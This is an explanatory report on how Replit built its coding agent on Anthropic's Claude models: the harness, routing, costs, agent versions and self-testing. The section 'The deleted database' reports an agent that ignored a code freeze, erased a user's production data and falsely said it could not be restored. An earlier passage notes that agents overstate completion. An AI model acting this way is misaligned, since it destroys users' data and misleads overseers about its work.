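# Replit's reliance on Anthropic's Claude models before October 2026

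## What is Replit, and how does it use other companies' AI models?

Replit is a software company in San Francisco that lets people write, run and host programs from a web browser. Amjad Masad, its chief executive, started it in 2016. Its main product is now Replit Agent, an AI system that plans, writes, tests and deploys an application from a plain-language description. Many of its users are not programmers. They describe the result they want to an AI and edit little or none of the code, a practice usually called vibe coding.

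The AI models behind Replit Agent come mostly from other companies. Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models and sell access to them to businesses like Replit. From 2024, Replit Agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. In October 2026, Masad said on stage that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic, but an unnamed source disputed this. Whether Masad was right depends partly on what counts as "working with" a provider, which is hard to settle without knowing how the product works.

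### From a coding website to Replit Agent

*Replit*, a profile by Bello, Harrison and Chatterjee (2025) for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, traces the idea for Replit to Masad's time at Yahoo in Jordan. He was trying to learn four new programming languages a year and had no portable place to practice them. He and a classmate, Max Shawabkeh, wrote a program that let people code in a browser and released it free as repl.it. A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is a prompt that takes a line of code, runs it and prints the result. Masad later worked at Codecademy, which had used his code in its first version, and at Facebook. Meanwhile, the half-abandoned project gathered 10,000 users. He left Facebook in 2016 to turn it into a business, and according to Sacra, which researches private companies, Haya Odeh and Faris Masad founded the company with him.

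Programmers normally have to install a language, add packages, connect a database and find a server to host the result. In those years, Replit handled this setup for them and let them work in a browser. Sacra describes its early users as students and young programmers, many of them on Chromebooks or other low-powered computers. Y Combinator, the start-up program that admitted Replit in its Winter 2018 group, still lists it as a collaborative coding environment for developers.

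Replit Agent changed who could use the site. Bello and colleagues describe how the agent worked in early 2025. The user says what the application should do. The agent proposes a plan, including the languages and packages it would use, and the user approves it or asks for another. The agent then installs what it needs, writes a first prototype and saves a checkpoint the user can return to. The user asks for changes in conversation. The agent can also create the database. When the user presses a button to deploy the application, the agent packages it and sends it to Google Cloud, which hosts it. Masad contrasted this with rival tools, whose users might generate an application in one product, improve it in a second and deploy it through a third.

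Replit's older business gave the agent somewhere to work, since every project already came with files, a running machine and a route to the public internet. But the agent also had a new kind of customer, such as a shop owner who has never programmed. Unlike a student learning to code, who could read a faulty program and fix it, the shop owner depends on the agent to notice the fault. This is one reason the choice of model matters so much to Replit.

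Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, speaks for the company on most questions about models. He joined from Google Labs in June 2023 as vice president of AI, more than a year before the agent became the center of the product.

The number of Replit users is uncertain. Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, an undated customer story, gives more than 50 million in one place and more than 40 million in another, without defining a user. Its examples include marketing teams that build dashboards, sales teams that connect their customer databases, and companies such as Zillow and Duolingo that make internal tools. Replit sells Free, Core, Pro and Enterprise plans; in August 2026, Core cost $20 a month and Pro $100. Replit's newest product, Missions, which Replit (2026) introduced in November, goes beyond single applications. A customer sets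 a goal and a budget, and a group of agents works toward the goal. In Replit's own trial, the agents built an application-monitoring system in two days, within a $3,000 budget.

### One request, from the browser to the model and back

Suppose a hair salon owner who already has a website on Replit types, "Add a page where customers can book a time." The browser sends this request to Replit, not to Anthropic or OpenAI. Replit keeps the salon's project in a sandbox, a small virtual computer isolated from all the others. The isolation matters because the agent will run code that no person has read. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein et al., 2026) describes sandboxes that each run their own operating-system kernel, on a platform with hundreds of millions of projects.

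A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, instructions and checks. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) explains the need for one using the ChatGPT of November 2022, which had no tools or search, only its training data and what the user had typed. A harness connects the model to things outside the conversation. The most basic of these, according to Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering*, is a set of files. A model can work directly only on the text that fits into its context, so the files hold the rest, and a record of their earlier versions lets the agent undo a mistake. For the salon, the harness combines Replit's standing instructions, the owner's request, the relevant parts of the website's code and a description of the available tools into one long text.

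The default model receives that text unless the user or the system picks another. Forlini (2026) reports in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that since August 2026, Core and Pro customers have started in Free Mode, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If the agent finds the task too hard for Luna, it passes the work to a stronger model and returns to Free Mode as soon as it can. This automatic choice is called model routing. With a Core or Pro plan, the salon owner can instead choose a model by hand in the two higher modes, Power and Max, according to Replit's *Model selector*, a documentation page from late November 2026.

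The harness sends the text to the chosen model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The company making the requests pays by use. Requests can go directly to the model's provider or through a cloud company that also offers the provider's models. According to Anthropic, Replit runs Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform.

The model returns text, which is sometimes a message for the user but in this kind of work is more often a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The model cannot change the salon's website directly, so the harness carries out the action in the sandbox, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the model requests no further action and the owner sees a booking page.

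Each turn of the cycle costs money because providers charge for both the text sent to the model and the text it produces. They measure this text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. The harness normally resends the earlier steps with every call, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps. For example, if the first call contained 10,000 tokens and each step added 1,000, the fiftieth call would contain 59,000 tokens, but the fifty calls together would send about 1.7 million. That total is 50 × 10,000 for the starting text plus 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) for the accumulated steps. Providers usually discount repeated text, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

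These tokens are a direct cost of serving the customer, so they reduce Replit's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. If the salon owner pays $20 in a month and uses $9 of tokens and $3 of hosting, Replit keeps $8, a gross margin of 40%. If the same work takes twice as many tokens, the model bill is $18 and Replit loses $1. These figures are also illustrative. An ordinary software company has much less of this problem because an extra hour of use costs it almost nothing.

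A good harness can make a cheaper model more reliable. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports a test in which Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times with an added layer of specifications and checks and ten times without it. An evaluator then ran 178 tests that the agents had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol passed them all in every run, with or without the layer, so the layer only raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model passed in three runs out of ten without the layer and in all ten with it, and a successful run with the layer still cost less than one by GPT-6 Sol without it. This was a single task, and Replit's harness is different and much larger. Still, the result suggests why a company that owns a harness might try to move routine work to cheaper models. In the Anthropic customer story, Catasta compares the arrangement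 to a car in which the provider supplies the engine and Replit builds everything around it.

Applications built on Replit can also use AI models. If the salon's website includes a chatbot that answers customers, the site will need its own model after the agent has finished building it. Replit lets such applications call models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at the providers' public prices and charges the use to the Replit customer's credits. An agent running on an OpenAI model can therefore build an application that uses Claude.

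### The Claude and OpenAI models

Anthropic sells Claude in several lines. Replit used Sonnet, the middle line, for long stretches of ordinary development, and Opus, which is larger and more expensive, for harder decisions. Fable is newer, and Replit's menus listed it alongside Opus by July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation includes Luna, which is small and cheap, and Sol, which Replit groups with the higher-performance models. The GPT-6 generation includes Astra and another model named Sol, so "Sol" alone could refer to either generation's model.

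In the table, "by" marks a month in which the model was already available; it may have come out earlier.

| Model | Provider | Released | Connection with Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | The model with which Replit settled on Claude |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Ran the second version of Replit Agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Sustained development work in Agent 4, the fourth version |
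| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | Harder design decisions in Agent 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | By July 2026 | Recommended model in Replit Design, a tool for visual mock-ups |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | By July 2026 | Available in Replit Design |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | By July 2026 | Runs Free Mode |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July 2026 | Available in Replit Design |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By September 2026 | Successor generation to GPT-5.6 |

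### What "working with" a provider can mean

In the simplest sense, Replit works with a provider if it sends requests to the provider's models and pays for them. Making one of those models the default is a larger commitment, because most people never change a default, so the provider can expect much of the traffic. A commercial partnership goes beyond buying tokens at the listed price, and might include a discount, early access to unreleased models, help from the provider's engineers or joint announcements. Replit could give up any one of these and keep the others.

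In late July 2026, Replit offered four models in Replit Design and marked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the recommended one. On August 19 it made Free Mode, and with it OpenAI's Luna, the default for Core and Pro customers building with the agent. Replit and OpenAI announced the August launch jointly, and Catasta told Forlini that it was the first of many. The Replit Design menu also included other suppliers, among them the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 Masad praised in an August interview with Platformer. A model's place on that menu is evidence that Replit used it, but gives little information about the terms between Replit and the supplier.

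For business customers, the default is now automatic routing rather than a particular model, according to Replit's *Enterprise model controls*. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), which announced the feature in August, describes a system that chooses a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost, from those the customer's administrators have approved. Replit can therefore raise or lower a provider's share of the work by adjusting the router, without changing the menus customers see or needing to announce anything.

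The same documentation still listed Anthropic as a current provider in early December 2026, with instructions for administrators to keep at least one model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enabled. The *Model selector* page of late November pictured Claude Fable 5 as the selected model. Pictures in documentation can be out of date, but if these were current, customers could choose Claude some weeks after Masad's statement. The documentation does not show how often they did so or under what contract Replit offered it.

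The contract was not necessarily with Anthropic alone. A company that uses Claude through Google Cloud could have a dispute with Anthropic, lose its discounts and joint launches, and still use the models as a Google customer. It would probably notice the difference most when a new model came out. Catasta described receiving early research previews from Anthropic and launching a new version of the agent on the same day as the new model. A customer without early access would have to start testing on the day of the release.

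## Why did Replit build its agent on Claude in 2024?

Replit spent about four years adding AI to its editor before it settled on Claude, and it trained its own models for part of that time. The company hoped its records of how people write software would give those models an advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, made an agent workable without that data.

### From GPT-3 to Replit's own models

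Masad traces his interest in AI for programming to a 2012 paper. *On the Naturalness of Software* argued that code is statistically similar enough to ordinary language for a program to learn to predict it. In Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, a podcast interview from early 2025, he says he tried something with machine learning every year and first saw a glimpse of success with OpenAI's GPT-2.

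GPT-3 followed in June 2020, and Replit was one of the first companies to build on it. Within a few months, Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to the model. Bello and colleagues report that Replit could then no longer use GPT-3 the way it wanted. Replit also tried to make an agent out of GPT-3, but the agent never worked. The model could take in very little text at a time, so Replit had to condense each function the model wrote into one sentence and feed that sentence back.

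Ghostwriter, the AI product that Replit launched in August or September 2022, was less ambitious. It suggested the next piece of code while a programmer typed, as GitHub's Copilot did. It ran on CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce that Replit had compressed to make it faster. In Latent Space's May 2023 interview *Training a SOTA Code LLM in 1 week and Quantifying the Vibes*, Reza Shabani, then Replit's head of AI, says the company next tried fine-tuning CodeGen, which means continuing its training on chosen examples. The fine-tuned models did well on HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, but failed what the staff called AmjadEval, in which Masad tried the model by hand. Replit then decided to train its own model from scratch.

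| Model | Date | Parameters | Starting point | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Ghostwriter model | August or September 2022 | One of the smaller CodeGen sizes | Salesforce's CodeGen | Code completion |
| replit-code-v1-3b | May 2023 | 2.7 billion | Trained from scratch | Code completion |
| Replit Code V1.5 3B | October 2023 | 3.3 billion | Trained from scratch | Code completion |
| Replit Code Repair 7B | April 2024 | 7 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, an open Chinese model | Fixing errors that the editor had flagged |

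All of these models had few parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Willison (2023), in *replit-code-v1-3b*, recorded the model's release on May 3, 2023, and found the first experiments with it promising. Replit said it trained the model on 525 billion tokens of code. It trained the model's successor on a trillion, and trained a second version of that successor further on its users' public code. In their conference talk *Building AI For All*, Masad and Catasta (2023) said Replit kept its models small for speed. Code suggestions are useful only if they appear almost at once, and Replit wanted 95% of them to arrive within a quarter of a second.

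Most code models learn from finished files, but Replit had a record of the steps programmers took as they worked, such as naming something in one file, changing a second file to match, running the program, seeing an error and fixing it. Shabani wanted to train the next model on these sequences so that it could operate the editor itself, as an autonomous agent.

Replit Code Repair 7B was a first step in that direction. *Building LLMs for Code Repair* (2024) describes how Replit used its edit records to reconstruct each project as it stood when an error appeared. Users' own fixes were too inconsistent, so Replit used large existing code models to produce the corrections. On Replit's own test of 389 errors, GPT-4 Turbo was the only larger model that came close to the finished model. The others included Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time. However, each task in the test involved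 only a single error in a single file.

### Why earlier models could not run an agent

A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from a completion model, but when an agent makes a mistake, its next step builds on it. Suppose an application takes 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and any failure ruins the result. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰. That is about 8% when each step is 95% reliable and about 61% when each is 99% reliable, so an improvement of four percentage points per step produces nearly eight times as many finished applications.

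In practice, steps depend on each other. A badly designed database makes everything after it harder. LangChain's *Transforming how users build software from scratch, to code, to application*, an account of the first Replit Agent, notes that early steps tended to succeed most often and that reliability then dropped. But an agent can also notice a failure and try again. If it catches four out of five failures and retries each once with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all 50 steps succeed about 55% of the time.

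Replit's first agent must have relied heavily on such recoveries. Around 90% of its tool calls succeeded, according to ZenML's summary of a talk by Catasta. If every failed call had ended the job, the agent would have completed a 50-step job about once in 200 attempts.

Some mistakes are hard to notice because each edit looks correct by itself. On the hair salon's booking page, a form in one file might send the appointment under the name "start_time", code in a second file reads it, and a third file defines where the database stores it. If the model changes the name in only one of them, the page still loads, but the bookings disappear. To avoid this, a model has to take several files into account when it edits one.

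According to Masad, the models of early 2024 fell just short of this standard. Agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one function at a time and tested each before going on, which Replit considered too expensive for a whole application. He also calls OpenAI's models "lazy" because, when asked for a complete program, they sometimes stopped and left a comment in place of the remaining code. Most of the people Replit wanted to reach could not write the missing code themselves.

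### The decision and the launch

Masad had once said that such an agent might not be possible within the decade. Albergotti (2025) reports in Semafor's *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* that Masad was unsure it would work even after he set up a task force to build one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the new factor.

ZenML counts about 15 months of development before the launch, which would put the start around June 2023, the month Catasta joined. Masad's account begins in March 2024, when a member of the AI team showed him a rough prototype that convinced him an agent was feasible. He assigned the whole company to it. Replit laid off staff that May, partly to save money and partly to drop other projects. For months the team kept fixing bugs but couldn't get the agent to stay coherent.

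Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* ranks the model first among the 60 that the research group was tracking at the time. In Anthropic's internal test of fixing bugs or adding functions in existing projects, Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, even though Sonnet cost no more than Anthropic's previous mid-range model. Masad thought the important difference was that Sonnet could write thousands of tokens of coherent code in one go, without leaving gaps.

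LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, provides the most direct evidence that the model made the difference. Replit had tried fine-tuning for file edits, one of the hardest parts of the agent's work, without a breakthrough. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet significantly improved the edits.

Catasta gives similar reasons in Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, an earlier version of the customer story. He says that most of what the agent does is code, and that Claude is "by far the best model available" for it. He also says that Claude produces a set of interconnected files that form a working application. In the later version, he says Replit made its choice when Sonnet 3.5 came out.

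Anthropic selected the quotations on these marketing pages, which don't name the models Replit rejected or include any test results. But the judgment was common. Latent Space observed a shift toward Claude 3.5 Sonnet among AI engineers in July 2024 that lasted through the end of the year, and Bello and colleagues name it as the model behind two competing code editors, Cursor and Windsurf.

Masad set the agent's launch for September 5, 2024, his birthday. At least one team member quit, believing the agent was not ready, and Masad later conceded that this person was "partially right". About 15 developers and influencers had tried the agent before the launch. Replit first released it to Core plan subscribers, and Plushcap's *September 2024 Summaries* (2024) records the company's warning to treat it as "alpha" software, an early test version.

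The design of this first agent shows that Replit was still far from trusting the model. A single agent managing all the tools made too many errors, so Replit divided the work among a manager, several editors and a verifier, each with as small a task as possible. The verifier checked the code and often asked the user questions. Early adopters were enthusiastic, but many later users were disappointed, and Masad has called the launch version "kind of crappy". Replit kept the beta label until December.

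### Which Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Albergotti says the model that made the agent possible was the one that set a record on a coding test in October 2024, but the agent had already been on sale for more than a month by then. The dates conflict because Anthropic used the same name for two models. It released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgrade on October 22 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024).

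Replit Agent launched on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Masad dates the breakthrough to that month and separately describes seeing "3.5 V2" when Anthropic introduced computer use, the ability to operate a screen and mouse. The October announcement already mentions Replit Agent as a product and says Replit was developing a feature for it that would test applications as they were being built. Google Cloud's *Replit: From idea to application in minutes* says that Replit chose the "updated" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this can only refer to a switch after the launch. It also says that the upgrade improved the model enough for Replit to speed up its plans for the agent.

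SWE-bench tests models on real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project as it was just before the developers fixed it and has to write its own fix. Graders then run the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the model has not seen. Some of the original problems were impossible to solve from the information given, so a later version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 that human reviewers found solvable.

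On SWE-bench Verified, the June model scored 33.4% and the October model 49.0%, compared with a previous record of 45%. These scores measure a model together with its harness. Anthropic used a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* reports 38.0% for the October model and 29.8% for GPT-4o in its own runs, so Claude still led, though with a lower score. Anthropic also found that the October model corrected itself more often than older ones and was less likely to repeat the same mistake, which may have mattered more than the record for an agent that works through dozens of steps.

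The record was modest by later standards. Codesota's *SWE-bench* lists 1.96% for Claude 2 on the original test in October 2023 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 by April 2026. OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on the Verified version, partly because the solutions may have been in models' training data. The test also did not closely match Replit's needs, since repairing an established Python library is different from building a new application for someone who cannot read code. The October score came too late to influence the choice made in June.

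### The end of Replit's own model

Replit moved away from its own models gradually. In September 2023 it announced that it would use the most advanced model on the market, then GPT-4. Bello and colleagues explain this choice by transfer learning, meaning that a model trained on a wide range of material often does better at a particular task than one trained mainly for it. But Replit released its own Code V1.5 a month later and Code Repair the following spring. Small models still made sense for quick, narrow jobs inside the editor.

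The agent's success gave Replit less reason to build a larger model of its own. By January 2025, Albergotti reports, Replit had given up on a proprietary model, though it still planned to use its data to fine-tune larger models from other companies. Its staff had shrunk by half, to about 65 people. Masad said that getting this far without Replit's data "poses a lot of questions for the industry". It also raised a question for Replit, whose competitors could buy the same model from Anthropic.

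Replit also used other models alongside Claude. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash powered features of Replit Assistant, a lighter tool for explaining and changing code. The company also kept testing alternatives for the agent. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Masad's team stopped its other work to try it, and he concluded that it fell far short of Claude Sonnet for coding.

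## What work did Claude do inside Replit Agent?

Claude planned the applications, designed their databases and wrote their code. Replit's software ran that code in a sandbox, saved earlier versions and put the finished application online. In 2024 Replit left most testing to the user, but a year later the agent tested applications in a browser with scripts Claude had written.

### One build, step by step

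Suppose the salon owner has no website and asks Replit Agent to build one with online booking. The steps below apply to versions 3 and 4 of the agent, except where they mention an earlier one.

Users' requests are often very short. ZenML's *Autonomous Coding Agent Evolution*, a summary of a talk Catasta gave in 2025, describes users who type two lines, as they would to ChatGPT. Others have Claude turn their idea into a long specification and expect Replit to follow every item. According to LangChain, the instructions that the harness added in version 1 were long and included worked examples, and tags marked where each part of the text began and ended. As a project grew, the harness used a model to condense the record of earlier steps so that the text would still fit in the context window.

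Claude breaks the request into tasks, such as building a list of services, a calendar, a booking form and a private page where the owner can see the day's appointments. The harness saves the plan and the task list as files, so they aren't lost when it condenses the conversation.

Claude then designs the database. It might choose three tables, for customers, services and appointments, and add a rule that no stylist can have two appointments at once. If it leaves out the rule, the owner may not find out until two customers arrive for the same stylist at the same time. Replit creates the database and connects the application to it. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that another company, Neon, hosted the databases used during development until December 2025, when Replit began putting new ones on its own service, Helium.

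Claude then writes the code, usually across many files. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 did the sustained work in version 4, while Opus 4.7 handled architectural decisions and complex changes to several files. For example, if the owner opened a second salon, every appointment would need a location, so Claude would have to change the form, the calendar, the database and the owner's page together.

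Version 1 of Replit Agent had more than 30 tools, each needing several arguments. Replit found the standard format for tool requests in OpenAI's API too unreliable, so it had the model write each request in a restricted form of Python instead. Model providers later put much more work into tool use, and version 2 switched to the models' built-in format.

Once the application can run, the harness starts it in the sandbox and gives Claude any error messages. If the booking form sends a phone number to a column that doesn't exist, the database returns an error, and Claude has to work out from the message whether to change the form or the table. The agent then tests the application in a browser, and each failure leads to another edit and another run.

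Claude has little to do with deployment. Replit creates a separate production database for live data when the owner first publishes the site. When the owner publishes an update, Replit works out what changes that database needs and makes them after the owner approves.

### From a few minutes to six hours

In 2024, Catasta told LangChain, "We don't strive for full autonomy." He wanted users to stay involved. In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, Catasta (2025) compared the agent he wanted to a driverless taxi, whose passenger has no steering wheel, because he said Replit's users could not be expected to make technical decisions.

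| Version | Released | Main Claude models | Work without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few minutes at most |
| 2 | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4 from May | 10 to 15 minutes |
| 3 | September 2025 | Sonnet 4 in the months before the launch | Up to 200 minutes |
| 4 | March 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, with Opus 4.7 from April | More than six hours, according to Anthropic |

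Better models account for only part of this increase. Version 2 appeared on February 25, 2025, just after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Ben's Bites, a newsletter about AI products, reports that Replit had rebuilt the agent from scratch. Catasta credited both the new models and Replit's own software. Separating the two effects would require testing each version of the harness with both the old and new models.

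Version 2 made users wait almost ten times as long. Catasta considered this acceptable because he ranked speed far below the quality and cost of the result. He said the complaints faded after about a week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the main loop, while smaller, faster models handled minor jobs.

Replit also tracked the share of users who edited code by hand in the code editor. It fell from about one in four to one in ten, which Catasta took as a sign that the agent was improving. But Catasta (2025), in *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Building Replit Agent v2*, also said that Replit had gradually hidden the editor, so some of the decline may have happened because fewer people could find it.

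Replit's September 2025 release note gives version 3's 200 minutes as an upper limit, whereas the 10 to 15 minutes for version 2 were what the agent regularly managed. In its customer story, Anthropic calls version 4's six hours a tenfold improvement over "previous agent capabilities", but six hours is less than twice version 3's limit. Replit had already called version 3 "10x more autonomous" than version 2, so Anthropic may have repeated an older comparison.

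Version 4 also let users explore mock-ups before the agent wrote any code, run several tasks at once and build in the same project as their teammates, according to Replit's release note of March 13, 2026. Replit switched Power, its mode for difficult work, to Opus 4.7 about five weeks after the launch, according to its release note of April 17, 2026.

By mid-2026, Replit was using its most expensive Claude model sparingly. Replit's *Agent modes* describes a setting called High effort, which used Claude Fable 5 only for hard requests. The setting could roughly double the cost of the hardest tasks but added little to the cost of simple ones.

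### How the agent tests an application

An application can look finished even though parts of it, which Catasta calls "painted doors", do nothing. A button may have no code behind it, or a page may show invented customers instead of the ones in the database. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every application had at least one broken feature.

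The second finding follows from the first, because if ten independent features each worked 70% of the time, all ten would work at once only about 3% of the time. Catasta did not give the number of applications or say what counted as a broken feature.

Version 1 relied on users to find these faults, but they did not want to click every button. Asking the model instead is unreliable, because it may report that a task is complete when it isn't. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own work on long-running agents, which tended to praise their output even when a person could see it was mediocre.

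Since version 3, the agent has tested its own work. For the salon, it would write a short program using Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. The program opens the booking page, enters a name, chooses Tuesday at ten and presses "Book". Then it reloads the page and checks that the appointment is still there, because a page can display a new booking that was never saved. The agent can also query the database and read the application's logs. Replit can keep the test and run it again after later changes.

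At first, the same agent wrote the code and operated the browser. Mixing code edits with browser observations confused it, so Replit moved testing to a subagent, a separate run of a model that starts with only the information it needs. The subagent tests the application, passes its last observation to the main agent and discards the rest. Subagents also let Replit condense the main conversation less often, after 45 to 50 "memories" instead of about 35, though Catasta did not define a memory.

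According to Replit's *App Testing*, the agent can test only full-stack JavaScript web applications and those built with Streamlit, a Python tool. It runs tests when it judges that enough has changed, rather than after every message. If it cannot get past a login page, it asks the user to take over and continues without help after ten minutes. Replit charges for the tests according to the effort they take.

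In *Introducing Agent 3*, from September 2025, Replit described this system as three times faster and ten times more cost-effective than computer-use models, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic repeats the claim for version 4. In his talk, Catasta instead said the system was roughly ten times cheaper and ten times faster. According to the conference's notes on the talk, the conditions of the comparison are too poorly documented to reconcile the two speeds.

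Using a script plausibly saves some money because it requires fewer model calls. A computer-use model normally looks at a new screenshot after each action, so a booking test with 12 actions might need 12 calls. With a script, the agent needs one call to write the test and another to interpret the result, and it can repeat the test without rewriting it. But the published figures do not identify the computer-use model or the applications, or include the number of faults each method found. If a method costs a tenth as much per test but finds half as many faults, it costs a fifth as much per fault.

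The comparison is also between testing methods, so it gives no reason to prefer Claude to another provider's model. Anthropic credits Claude's vision with powering the self-testing in version 4. But according to Catasta, most tests in version 3 relied on scripts, logs and database queries, and the agent used screenshots only when other methods had failed. Replit may have used vision more in version 4, but in version 3 Claude's ability to write test code mattered more than its ability to read a screen.

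### A build of 36,000 lines

One of Anthropic's examples from version 4 is a customer's system for running a business, which connected eight administrative systems with eight client portals. The agent wrote more than 36,000 lines of code for it in a single session, working autonomously for roughly 400 minutes.

This is good evidence that the agent could keep working, but much weaker evidence that it built a good system. A programmer who needs a calendar can import an existing one in a few lines or write a new one in 500, and the shorter version is usually easier to maintain. An agent can also produce many lines by copying the same form into eight portals, and every correction then has to be made eight times. Anthropic calls the code "production-ready" but doesn't report test results, how many bugs were found later, what the session cost or whether anyone still used the system a month later.

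Catasta himself warned against using runtime as a "vanity metric". An agent can take a long time because the task is large or because it keeps making mistakes. He preferred to measure autonomy by how long the user could go without making a technical decision. By that standard, an agent that finishes a small change in two minutes without help is also autonomous.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, between the releases of versions 2 and 3, Replit Agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours in nine days building an application with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on code changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least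 1,196 companies. It also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations afterward from the text of the conversation.

The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Lemkin's agent used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it does not say which model issued the commands. It notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubts that a quickly built trial project should be called "production". Replit's documentation already explained how to roll back a project, including its database.

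Claude made a serious mistake, but it caused data loss because of Replit's design. Each application on Replit then had a single database for development and live use, and the agent could change it freely. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation that the harness did not enforce.

A better model would make such mistakes rarer, but that isn't enough on a large platform. If a model mistakenly issued one destructive command in every million, and the platform's agents together issued five million commands a day, about five such mistakes would happen daily. None of them could change live data if the agents had no permission to do so.

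Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduced. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit started separating development and production databases that weekend, at first as a test feature for new applications. The agent can now change only the development database. It can read live data through a read-only copy, so a mistaken command to delete customers from that copy would fail, whichever model wrote it.

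Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that it could tell users about rollback. Replit's release note of September 5, 2025 introduced Plan mode, which lets users discuss changes without the agent making them. SaaStr welcomed the fixes but doubted that a planning mode was a true code freeze.

The recovery system did not depend on Claude. According to Neon, Replit could restore a project's database to an earlier moment, typically within the previous seven days, by creating a branch of it. Creating a branch is quick because it shares unchanged data with the original. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes a similar system for files, which lets an agent experiment on a copy of a project.

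Publishing an update can still delete live data. Suppose the agent renames the column "phone" to "mobile" in the salon's development database. Replit's publishing system prompts the owner to confirm the rename. Without that confirmation, it drops the old column and every phone number in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets users test them on a copy of the live database. But the user, who may not know what a column is, still has to give the final approval.

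### Which parts depended on Claude?

The sandbox, databases, checkpoints, browser and publishing system would work with another model. The tests the agent had already written would too, because Playwright runs them without a model. The project's plans and notes are ordinary files, which a new model could read before continuing. Catasta said that most tasks, including ambitious ones, fit within 200,000 tokens if the harness manages the text well, so a replacement would not need an unusually large context.

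Planning, database design, coding and repair need a capable model, though not necessarily Claude. In 2024, Claude was hard to replace, especially for file edits, but by August 2026, OpenAI's Luna was handling routine work in Free Mode.

The prompts are harder to move to another model. In 2025, Replit did not let users choose the agent's model, partly because it would have had to maintain a separate set of prompts for each one. Catasta said that going from one set to three would take a lot of work. A harness may also contain workarounds for one model's habits. In its own long-running agents, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work too early when it seemed to be running out of room. Condensing the conversation was not enough, so Anthropic's harness had to restart the model with a fresh context and a written handover. For a model without this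 habit, the restarts might only add cost and delay.

By the summer of 2026, Replit had done at least some of this work. In a release note dated July 31, 2026, Replit announced that users could choose the agent's primary model, which does most of a task. Replit also added a way to send one prompt to up to four models, each running its own agent and producing its own version of the application. Its documentation gives an example comparing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agent could therefore run on models from at least three providers, although this alone does not show that they built equally good applications.

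## What did each company gain, and what did Replit risk?

Until mid-2026, Replit relied on Anthropic for most of its agent's work. Besides the tokens it paid for, Replit got early access to new models and a share of Anthropic's publicity. Anthropic got a growing customer and a public example of what Claude could do for people who cannot program. Replit took the larger risk because it had built its main product around Claude, while Anthropic could lose Replit without much harm.

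### Buying Claude through Google

Anthropic describes Replit as a major customer for Claude on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for running AI models. Replit already hosted its users' applications with Google, so it could add Claude to its existing arrangement. Many companies buy Claude this way because they don't have to set up a new contract, account and payment system.

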